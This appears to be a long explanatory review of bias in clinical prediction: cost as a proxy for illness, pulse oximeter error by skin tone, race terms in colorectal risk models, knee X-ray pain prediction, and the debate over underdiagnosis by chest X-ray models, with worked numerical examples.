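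In the invented hospital, adding sex made the predictions worse when doctors under-recorded women's outcomes. Adding race to a cost model can do similar harm. Suppose each chronic condition costs $4,000 a year in White patients and $3,000 in Black patients, and that both groups are equally large and equally ill. A model that uses only the number of conditions predicts $3,500 for each condition. Its cost predictions are wrong for both groups, but it ranks patients correctly by illness. If the developer adds race, the cost predictions become exact, but a Black patient needs four conditions to get the $12,000 score that a White patient gets with three. An auditor who checked whether adding race improved the cost predictions would choose the model that ranks patients less accurately by illness.

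Mhasawade and colleagues saw this effect in synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic the original records. The data covered 48,784 patient-years. When they trained a cost model without race, White patients at the 55th percentile had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race to the model made the costs equal but widened the gap in illness.

The commercial score had a similar fault even though it did not use race, probably because its inputs included the previous year's costs. Someone who has trouble getting care one year is likely to have trouble the next, so past costs could carry the effect of poor access into the prediction.

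According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), a covariate worsens predictions of the true outcome if, given the other covariates, it is associated with the true outcome in one direction and with the stand-in in the other. Race appears to meet this condition here, since Black patients were sicker but had lower costs. Correcting the errors after training doesn't avoid the problem if the correction relies on the same records. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proves that enforcing fairness on biased outcome labels necessarily leaves predictions for the groups miscalibrated for the true outcome.

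### Illness records also depend on access to care

The number of chronic conditions is itself a stand-in outcome, because a condition enters the records only if somebody diagnoses it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related characteristics. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes the problem with a simple equation:

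recorded outcome = true outcome × tested

Each term is 1 or 0, so the records show an untested patient as healthy.

In the cost study, this kind of error would probably make the bias look smaller than it was. If doctors had recorded 90% of White patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients' conditions, the true averages at the 97th percentile would be 4.2 and 6.0 instead of 3.8 and 4.8. For recording errors to account for the whole gap, the records would need to list 26% more conditions for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. That seems unlikely, because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9). But they had more emergency visits and days in hospital, which also produce diagnoses, so visit counts alone can't rule it out.

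Laboratory results are better evidence because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although someone still has to order the test. If doctors tested Black patients only when they were visibly ill, the results would exaggerate the gap. Missed diagnoses would have the opposite effect, making Black patients look healthier than they were, so it is reassuring that both diagnoses and laboratory results showed them to be sicker. The programme might also have changed enrolled patients' health, but the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect.

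This answer works only when the auditor has some idea which direction the error runs. Paulus and Kent give the example of thyroid and breast cancer, which doctors find more often in affluent communities because they look harder for them there. A model trained on those diagnoses could direct more screening to people who already get plenty of it, and the extra diagnoses would seem to confirm its predictions. An auditor who used recorded cancers as the second measure of need would also mistake more screening for more disease.

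Because of missed diagnoses, even the remedy's 26.7% share for Black patients could be too low. The safest comparison uses a measure taken from everyone, whether or not they see a doctor, such as the blood tests in the national survey that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used. But such a measure may be available for only a small sample. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased stand-in, and that without one it is unclear how to detect a biased stand-in.

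### Combining measures, and other scores

Some researchers avoid choosing a single outcome. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) treats health as a hidden quantity that affects several recorded ones, such as chronic conditions, costs and high blood pressure, and predicts the hidden quantity. Its model assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors. Combining measures reduces errors specific to one measure, but not errors they share. If poor access to care lowers both costs and diagnoses, a combined measure will also understate illness.

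*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests whether a small sample is enough to choose which outcome a model should predict. Its method, AEquity, compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions using 1,024 records, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. The researchers report that this was enough to identify the least biased outcome. A hospital could run such a test before building a full model, but it would still have to include a good measure of need among the outcomes it compares.

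Other widely used scores also predict use of care. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and the Johns Hopkins ACG model. A return to hospital depends partly on insurance, access and willingness to seek care, so the researchers warn that the scores could underestimate need in disadvantaged groups. None of the validation studies they found compared performance between the relevant groups, so this concern is based on the scores' design rather than on measured bias.

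Predicting cost is easier to defend in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people on Medicare, because the government's payments to plans have to cover costs. These plans account for more than $450 billion of spending a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025). A risk adjustment algorithm determines what the government pays each plan. But if a group has received too little care, a formula based on its past spending will give plans too little money to improve that care.

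Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, used data on 4.4 million people to test two ways to raise payments for minority racial and ethnic groups. One added constraints when fitting the payment regression, and the other adjusted the regression's predictions afterwards. Both met the researchers' fair spending targets without worsening the payment system's overall fit. But the targets depend on a judgement about how much a plan should spend on each group, which can't be derived from past spending.

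## Oxygen readings, family history and knee X-rays: covariates that are measured unequally

Health care cost understated how ill Black patients were because they received less care for the same conditions. A model's covariates can fail in the same way. If a device, an interview or a grading scale works less well for one group, the same recorded value means different things in different groups. An auditor who matches patients on that value is then comparing patients who actually differ.

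### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a fingertip, shines light through the skin to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Melanin absorbs some of that light, so skin colour can affect the result. Staff can check a reading against the reference measurement, a blood sample from an artery.

In 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings and blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other. The patients were either on extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital or in intensive care at one of 178 hospitals. For oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, the researchers counted how often the blood sample showed a saturation below 88%, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen.

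| Readings of 92–96% with hidden low oxygen | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation hardly changed them. But the percentages depend on how common low oxygen was among the patients as well as on the device. If it was more common among the Black patients, a larger share of their reassuring readings would be wrong even if the device worked equally well on everyone. Race is also only a rough guide to skin colour.

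Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They measured the skin colour of 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units with a handheld instrument and collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter readings and blood results. They compared readings at the same true saturation, which separates the device's error from differences in illness. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had supplied to people with COVID-19 for use at home.

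On average, the pulse oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the model. Even a difference this small matters because the health service told people at home to seek help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the five models still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and in 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were rarer for dark skin.

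Many readings lie close to a threshold, so a small shift moves a lot of them across it. Suppose that at a true saturation of 92%, a device's readings scatter around 93% with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 31% of them are above a threshold of 94%. If dark skin raises every reading by one point, that share rises to 50%.

The same shift can make the device look more accurate overall for dark skin. All five models read too low at high saturations, so a higher reading there is closer to the truth. Suppose four in five patients have a true saturation of 98%, and the device reads 97% on average for light skin and 98% for dark skin. Across all patients, the root mean squared error, which combines systematic and random error, is then 2.24 points for light skin and 2.19 for dark skin. But the device misses many more of the dark-skinned patients who need help. Martin and colleagues found that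 root mean squared error barely reflected the differences in missed cases. It is the only performance measure in the current international standard for oximeters. The standard requires data from only ten people and has no rule about skin tone.

Their patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers worsens the error, so the figures may not apply to people at home. But other studies have found the problem beyond adult intensive care. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, hidden low oxygen occurred in 9.6% of measurements in Black children and 5.8% in White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that readings in American veterans' hospitals were both more biased and less consistent for Black patients. Even after a blood sample had agreed with the oximeter, a later normal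 reading was less reliable for Black patients. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reading would not correct this inconsistency.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that undetected low oxygen is likely more common among Black patients than White ones, with other minority groups in between. The evidence on harm is weaker. It suggests that Black patients with undetected low oxygen get worse treatment, but the review found too few comparable studies to be sure.

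The error also affects diagnoses that depend on oxygen readings. Doctors grade sleep apnoea partly by counting the breathing disturbances that lower a patient's oxygen reading by 4%. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two cohorts in which researchers identified breathing disturbances from airflow. The share that also met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black participants than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. A severity score based on heart rate showed no comparable gap. In Black participants, this score was associated with cardiovascular events or death in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. A risk model that used oxygen-based severity as a covariate would understate illness in some Black patients, and a model trained to predict that severity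 would learn the same error.

Regulators have moved slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect oximeter readings. According to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*, it held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024 and issued draft guidance for manufacturers in January 2025. The draft asks them to test devices on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. It would allow average error to differ by 1.5 points across a range of skin tones slightly wider than the one between Martin and colleagues' light- and dark-skinned patients. A 1.5-point difference is at the upper end of what Martin and colleagues measured, so a device could meet the criterion and still miss far more cases of low oxygen in people with dark skin. They suggest that stricter limits may be necessary. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported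 in October 2026 that finalising the oximeter guidance was only a second-tier priority for the coming year.

### How a faulty record misleads a model

Oximeter errors shift a recorded value. Other records omit facts or contain false ones, and both faults weaken the link between covariate and outcome. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each and are equally healthy. In each group, 200 patients have a condition that carries a 30% risk, and the rest have a 5% risk, so the average risk is 10%. Group A's records are complete. In group B, doctors miss the condition in 100 of the 200 patients who have it. In a worse version, they also record it by mistake for 100 patients who don't have it.

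The actual risk of patients with a given record is then

risk = 5% + 25% × (share of these patients who really have the condition)

In group B, where the record is less accurate, only half of the 200 patients with the condition on record really have it, so their average risk is 17.5%. Of the 800 without it on record, 100 have it, so their average risk is 8.1%. The difference in risk between patients with and without the condition on record is therefore only 9 percentage points in group B, compared with 25 in group A. A model trained on both groups together, without group membership as an input, learns an average of these two differences.

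| | Missed entries: A | Missed entries: B | Missed and false entries: A | Missed and false entries: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition on record | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Actual risk, on record | 30% | 30% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Predicted risk, on record | 30% | 30% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Actual risk, not on record | 5% | 7.8% | 5% | 8.1% |
| Predicted risk, not on record | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
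| Mean predicted risk | 11.2% | 8.8% | 10% | 10% |

When the only errors are missed entries, the model predicts a lower average risk for group B, although the two groups are equally ill. When both kinds of error occur, the average predictions are correct, and the problem can be detected only by comparing predicted with actual risk separately for patients with and without an entry. The model relies too heavily on group B's records, so it overestimates risk for patients with an entry and underestimates it for those without.

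### Family history of colorectal cancer

People whose parents, brothers or sisters have had colorectal cancer are more likely to develop it, so risk calculators include family history. Clinicians tend to document it better for White patients. Patients who don't know their family history, or were never asked about it, may be recorded as having none.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested how unequal measurement of family history affects predictions. They used data on 53,805 Black and 24,031 White adults with no history of the cancer, from a study that recruited most of its participants at community health centres in twelve southeastern states. Black participants were less likely to report a family history (5.9%, compared with 8.4% of White participants) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% compared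 with 4.4%), even though they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years (1.5% compared with 1.3%).

After adjustment for age, the odds of developing the cancer were 1.74 times as high for White participants who reported a family history as for those who did not. For Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so reported family history did not help predict their risk.

The researchers then built two models using the inputs to a calculator from the US National Institutes of Health, such as age, sex, earlier screening, smoking and diet. One model left out race, while the other had one term that could raise or lower the predicted risk of all Black participants and another that let family history count differently for them.

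| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for family history, White participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Odds ratio for family history, Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Chance of ranking a future case above a non-case, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| The same, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Including race improved calibration in both groups and barely changed how well the model ranked people, but it did change who would be screened first. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample. The model without race placed too few of them in the high-risk half. With race included, they made up more than 69.1% of that half, which is consistent with their higher risk at a given age.

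The study is weaker evidence that race corrects for poor records. Missed family histories alone can't explain the odds ratio of 0.98 for Black participants, because most people with no reported history really have none. If half the Black participants with a family history had failed to report it, and it had carried the same risk as for White participants, the odds ratio would have fallen only from 1.74 to about 1.66. The rest of the gap must come from false reports, a link between family history and risk that really is weaker among Black participants, or chance. Chance could explain a fair amount of it, since the margins of error for the two groups overlap slightly (0.72 to 1.29 for Black participants and 1.25 to 2.38 for White ones).

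Most of the change in the high-risk half probably came from the general race term too. That term applied to all Black participants, while the separate weight for family history could affect only the 5.9% who reported one. Among people with no known family history, the general term gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of White participants, which Zink and colleagues attribute partly to differences in screening, access to care and environment. They found that family history remained less predictive for Black participants after controlling for education, income and insurance, and under other ways of coding family history and defining the cancer. These checks support a real difference in what a reported family history means, but they can't show how much of that difference comes from the quality of the records.

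### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a breakdown of the joint, on a scale from 0 to 4 by looking at an X-ray. The scale comes from decades-old research on White British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, which led researchers to look for causes outside the knee, such as stress. That inference assumes the grade reflects every source of pain in the knee.

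A 2021 study tested the assumption with data on 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The study trained a neural network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 of them to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone, then evaluated it on the remaining 1,295 people. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The table gives the gaps that remain after adjusting for each measure of severity.

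| Gap in pain score | No adjustment | Radiologist's grade | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's prediction for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs of painful damage that the grade left out, and these signs were more common in Black patients. The choice of outcome mattered because this network learned from patients' own reports of pain, whereas one trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would have learned what radiologists already look for.

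A network that inferred race from the image could produce the same numbers. It could predict more pain for Black patients whatever the state of their knees, and adjusting for its prediction would then shrink the gap without explaining it. In the study, the network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, so it was not merely identifying race, but it could have used race in addition to features of the knee.

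In a more informative experiment, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. That fifth is hard to attribute to race. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The additional reduction may come from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, which a network has to see to learn, or partly from race itself.

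The finding could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have the knee replaced. When the researchers used the network's prediction instead of the grade in a simple eligibility rule, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery rose from 11% to 22%. They had no data on how surgeons decide or on whether these patients would benefit, and they didn't know which features of the X-ray the network used. The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* nevertheless treats the study as a model for using algorithms to remedy disparities in health.

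### What matching does with unequal records

Controlling for a badly measured covariate can create a false gap between groups. In the version of the invented example with missed entries, groups A and B both have a 10% risk. An auditor who reweights group A until it has as many recorded cases as group B gets a risk of 7.5% for group A, against 10% for group B. Patients with the same records then seem to face different risks. This looks like outcome shift, and the auditor may look for a biological or social cause when the groups differ only in how the covariate was recorded. Researchers who adjusted knee pain for the radiologist's grade were in a similar position.

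The same adjustment can also hide a real gap. Suppose 20% of each group has a condition, but it is on record for all of those patients in group A and only half of those in group B. A hospital that flags everyone with the condition on record will flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Once an auditor matches patients on their records, the gap is zero, and group B appears to be healthier when the hospital has missed half of its cases. Matching Black and White patients on an oximeter reading of 94% would mislead in the same way, since more of the Black patients would have dangerously low oxygen.

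Risk-adjusted regression doesn't help here because it estimates risk from the same records, so it gives the 100 missed patients the 7.8% average risk of everyone in group B without an entry. Unequal measurement may also partly explain the gaps in errors that remained after matching in St Louis, but the hospital's covariates couldn't have shown whether it did.

An auditor needs a better measurement of the covariate for at least some patients in each group. For oxygen this is the arterial sample, and for family history it could be cancer registry entries for the patient's relatives. The auditor can then check how often the routine record disagrees with the better measurement in each group to judge whether matching on the routine record is safe. If a hospital's files contain both oxygen measurements for everyone, the difference between them partly indicates skin colour, which is one way a model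 could infer race from vital signs.

### Using race to correct for poor records

A model that includes group as a variable, and can weight the record differently in each group, predicts the right average risk for every combination of group and record. In the invented example with missed entries, it gives a group B patient with nothing on record a risk of 7.8% instead of 6.5%. Whether doctors should use such a model is contested. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* sets out the main objections, which are that individuals are judged by the average of their group and that people may be encouraged to treat race as a biological fact. Some institutions have removed race from their algorithms for such reasons. But the diabetes models became less accurate when researchers left race out, and that loss of accuracy can harm minority patients most.

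The best-known warning comes from kidney medicine, where doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine in the blood. The standard equations used to raise the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, based on a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle and therefore more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. There are similar arguments about race terms in lung function equations.

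The kidney adjustment resembles the one for family history, since both assume that the same recorded value means something different in Black patients. They differ in how an error would affect patients. The colorectal model's race term came from cancers that people went on to develop, and it moved more Black participants towards screening, where an error usually leads to an unnecessary test. The kidney adjustment moved Black patients away from treatment. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race can fail to improve predictions if the model overfits or learns from a biased outcome, as the cost model did when adding race widened the gap in illness.

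Race is also a crude basis for correction when the cause of the measurement error, such as skin colour, can itself be measured. Of Martin and colleagues' 903 patients, 455 had brown or dark skin, but only 177 were recorded as Black, and the ethnicity of 166 was unknown. A correction for Black patients would have missed many of the people whose readings were too high. Its size would also have had to vary with the device and the oxygen level. The sleep apnoea researchers reject separate diagnostic thresholds by race for similar reasons and want measurements that are accurate for everyone.

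Family history is a better candidate for a race term, because nobody can repair the old records of people whose parents died without a diagnosis. But the term corrects only the average. The model predicts 7.8% for every group B patient without an entry, although 100 of them have a 30% risk and 800 have a 5% risk. Asking these patients again about their family history might separate the two groups. If doctors start recording the condition properly in group B, the risk for patients without an entry will fall to 5%, but the model will keep predicting 7.8% until somebody retrains it.

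## Missed disease on chest X-rays: a disputed finding of bias

In the knee study, researchers could check the radiologist's grade against patients' own reports of pain. Such a check is rarely available for models that read chest X-rays, because developers usually train and test them on labels taken from radiologists' reports. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used labels of this kind and reported that models wrongly classified ill patients as healthy more often if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. Other researchers objected that the data were not enough to identify the cause of the difference.

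### The original claim

The researchers trained the same type of neural network on each of three public collections of X-rays, then on all three together. The network predicted a list of diseases and a "no finding" label. The training labels came from software that used the radiologists' reports to mark each disease as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. An X-ray was labelled "no finding" if no disease was marked present, so a patient whose radiologist only suspected pneumonia counted as healthy.

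Their measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of a group's ill patients whom the model calls healthy:

underdiagnosis rate = P(model predicts "no finding" | group, some disease on record)

This is a false positive rate in the paper's terms, because the model wrongly predicts "no finding", but each error is a missed illness. The model used one threshold for all groups. The table shows which groups had the highest rates.

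| Collection | X-rays | Sex | Age | Age, among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 371,858 | Women | Under 20 | Under 20 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 223,648 | Women | 20–40 | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US National Institutes of Health) | 112,120 | Men | Over 80 | Under 20 |
| All three | 707,626 | Women | Under 20 | Under 20 |

Only the Boston data included race and insurance, and they showed higher rates of missed disease in Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. Rates were often higher still for patients who belonged to two affected groups. The model missed more illness in Hispanic women than in White women, and the highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The National Institutes of Health data did not show this pattern, but they included few patients over 80, and the hospital they came from admits only people with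 illnesses that its researchers study.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of network on parts of the Boston and Stanford data and set the threshold so that it missed 20% of ill patients' X-rays overall. In Boston it missed 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients, and at Stanford it missed 23% and 20%, respectively.

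Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply less accurate for some groups. A model that makes more random mistakes on a group should miss more of its ill patients and also call more of its healthy patients ill. Instead, groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups. But this pattern appears whenever a group's scores lie closer to the "healthy" end of the scale, whatever the reason, so it rules out random error without identifying the cause.

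### Different patients

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, named three possible causes. In population shift, the groups differ in characteristics such as age. In prevalence shift, disease is more common in one group. In annotation shift, the same image would get a different label depending on the patient's group, for example because doctors overlook disease in one group.

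The Stanford data contain large differences of the first two kinds. Among women over 40, "no finding" applied to 7% of White patients and 9% of Black patients; among women under 40, the figures were 15% and 21%.

These percentages can change what a model should predict from the same image. Suppose a certain appearance on an X-ray is five times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones. The chance that a patient with this appearance is healthy is then 27% for a White woman over 40, 47% for a White woman under 40 and 57% for a Black woman under 40. A model that could recognise age and race from the image would be right to predict these numbers. With a threshold of 50%, it would call only the Black woman under 40 healthy, and it would miss ill patients in her group more often than in the other two.

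A difference in prevalence alone would not produce a gap in underdiagnosis rates if the model could not tell the groups apart, because those rates are calculated only among ill patients. But age is easy to see on an X-ray, and in Glocker and colleagues' model, younger patients clustered near the "no finding" end of the network's internal features. Whether models also use race is a separate question.

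The mix of diseases in each group can also affect how often a model misses disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their models missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Among Boston X-rays with some recorded disease, Glocker and colleagues counted an effusion on 38% of White patients' X-rays and 27% of Black patients'. If effusions are easier to spot than other diseases, the model will miss a larger share of Black patients' illnesses even if it reads every X-ray in the same way.

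Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a model disadvantages a group if it misses more of the group's ill members, even when low prevalence is the reason. But they also reported that the model's "no finding" predictions were more often right for women and young people than for men and older people, because fewer women and young people were ill.

### When the test labels share the bias

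Annotation shift is harder to deal with because it also affects the test data. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are ill, 200 with obvious signs on the X-ray and 200 with faint ones. Doctors recognise all the ill patients in group A, but in group B they overlook the faint signs and record "no finding". The researchers split the records at random into training and test data, so both parts contain the same mistake. The table compares three possible models.

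| | Ill on record, called healthy: A | Ill on record, called healthy: B | "No finding" on record, called ill: A | "No finding" on record, called ill: B | Truly ill, called healthy: A | Truly ill, called healthy: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every ill patient | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Copies the doctors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Misses faint signs in everyone | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

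The model that copies the doctors is the unfair one. It treats faint signs as disease in group A but as normal in group B, which is possible if it can tell the groups apart. The test records also contain the doctors' mistake, so the test shows no errors even though the model misses half of group B's ill patients.

The fair model correctly flags the 200 group B patients whose faint signs the doctors overlooked. These patients' records are labeled "no finding", so the test counts the predictions as false alarms and gives a false alarm rate of 25% in group B and 0% in group A.

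The third model is equally bad for both groups, but the test makes it look biased against group A. Patients with faint signs are recorded as ill only in group A, so the test counts the model's mistakes on these patients only in that group. If doctors mostly overlook faint disease in one group, the biased labels make the model's underdiagnosis of that group look smaller than it is. This kind of labelling mistake would not by itself produce the higher underdiagnosis rates among Black patients in Boston.

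Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out a contradiction. Researchers have to trust the test labels to interpret a gap as underdiagnosis. Because the data were split randomly into training and test sets, they then have to trust the training labels too, so the models can't have learned doctors' bias from them. This is a strong argument against the idea that the models amplified underdiagnosis by doctors, but it doesn't rule out other causes of algorithmic bias, such as too little training data on a group.

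The software that read the reports added errors of its own. On part of the Stanford data, its "no finding" label had an F1 score of 0.76 against radiologists' annotations, where 1 means perfect agreement. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the share of the same 650 X-rays marked "no finding" ranged from 2.5% to 19.8%, depending on which of five sources supplied the labels.

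Reweighting patients or adjusting thresholds can correct for population and prevalence shift, but Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images may be the only effective remedy for annotation shift. The data alone don't show which remedy is needed. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) explain that opposite accounts of how a dataset came about can fit it equally well. For example, a disease may be rarer in one group's records because the group is healthier or because its members have trouble getting to a clinic, and only outside knowledge can settle which is true.

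### The reply and the resampling test

*Nature Medicine* published this objection in 2022 with another, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and a reply from the original authors. According to *Diagnosis*, a short article by Lee (2022) for *The Pathologist*, they agreed with several points, including those on prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to produce the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models.

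Glocker and colleagues, including all three researchers who raised the first objection, tested how much of the race gap came from the make-up of the groups. They drew X-rays from the test data with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all, to create a sample in which White, Asian and Black patients were equally represented and had similar ages and rates of disease. They did not change the model.

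As with reweighting, this should close any gap that comes only from differences in age or recorded disease rates.

| Share of X-rays | Stanford: White | Stanford: Black | Boston: White | Boston: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, called "no finding", original test set | 20% | 23% | 19% | 25% |
| Ill, called "no finding", balanced test set | 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Effusion missed, original test set | 23% | 29% | 16% | 21% |
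| Effusion missed, balanced test set | 22% | 28% | 15% | 20% |

The race gap in "no finding" disappeared at Stanford and shrank from six points to one in Boston. The gap for pleural effusion hardly changed, so differences in age and prevalence do not explain that gap.

The effusion results at the two hospitals call for different remedies. In Boston, the model also gave Black patients fewer false alarms (16%, compared with 22% for White patients) and ranked their X-rays about as well as White patients'. Its scores for Black patients were too low for the shared threshold, so a lower threshold would have found more of their effusions. At Stanford, the model ranked Black patients' X-rays slightly less well in the balanced test set (0.85 compared with 0.87), and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Glocker's team later found a similar weakness in a larger proprietary model. Its performance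 on effusions in Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below that of a reference model across all groups, according to AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias*.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's patients. The gaps in the original test sets stayed about the same, which they took as a sign that the gaps came from the test patients, not the models. This evidence is weaker than the resampling results, because both models learned from mostly White patients at American hospitals and could share a fault.

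Like reweighting, resampling assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If doctors miss disease in Black patients, resampling treats the resulting label errors as a real difference in health.

### Newer models

Many researchers still compare unadjusted rates. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), for example, defines the underdiagnosis gap as the difference in false positive rates for "no finding" between the best and worst groups.

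*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined CheXzero, a model trained by matching X-rays with the text of their reports. Training used no disease labels, so labelling software can't have introduced a bias, although the radiologists who wrote the reports could have. In Boston, the model classified ill patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. The researchers confirmed that disease rates differed between the groups but did not adjust the gaps for age or prevalence.

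The comparison with radiologists is more informative. On 666 Stanford X-rays that radiologists had labeled by looking at the images, CheXzero's gaps between groups were larger than those of three other radiologists. Since the model and the radiologists read the same X-rays, differences in the patients can't fully explain this. But only about 5% of the patients in the Stanford collection are Black. If the test set has the same proportion, it contains about 36 X-rays of Black patients, and even fewer with any particular disease.

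Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, did control for age. They tested 117 models, each designed to detect one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. When they pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 models ranked patients significantly less well in one racial group than in another, but no model did so within either hospital. The pooled comparison was misleading because the groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions. All the Hispanic test patients, for example, came from the Boston hospital.

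When the researchers compared patients in the same age band, at the same hospital and with the same X-ray view, 88 of the 117 models still had significantly different false positive rates by race, meaning false alarms rather than missed illness. Rates of missed cases differed significantly in at most six models. The test is imprecise because the groups were small, and the researchers did not equalise disease prevalence or test the "no finding" label. The results point more to a problem with the shared threshold than to a general failure to recognise disease in one group.

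Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, controlled for age and prevalence. They asked five models that answer questions about images whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Their 6,048 questions covered every combination of sex, three age bands and seven findings, with equal numbers of X-rays that did and did not show the finding. They found no significant gap by sex or age in a test that could reliably detect gaps of about five points. The data did not include race.

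Equal results across groups did not make the models safe. Two of the five missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so they had no gap between groups. They also explained in fluent medical language why each lung looked normal. The study tested the models on single findings, so it can't show whether the age gap in "no finding" would remain after the same balancing.

### Which part of the claim stands

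Several teams have reproduced the original finding that, with a shared threshold, these models call ill patients healthy at different rates in different groups. Differences in age and recorded disease rates explain most of the race gap for "no finding", at least in the Boston and Stanford data. Nobody has shown that the models amplify underdiagnosis by doctors, and these labels aren't enough to determine whether they do. The effusion gap is better evidence of a fault that affects Black patients, though its cause remains unknown.

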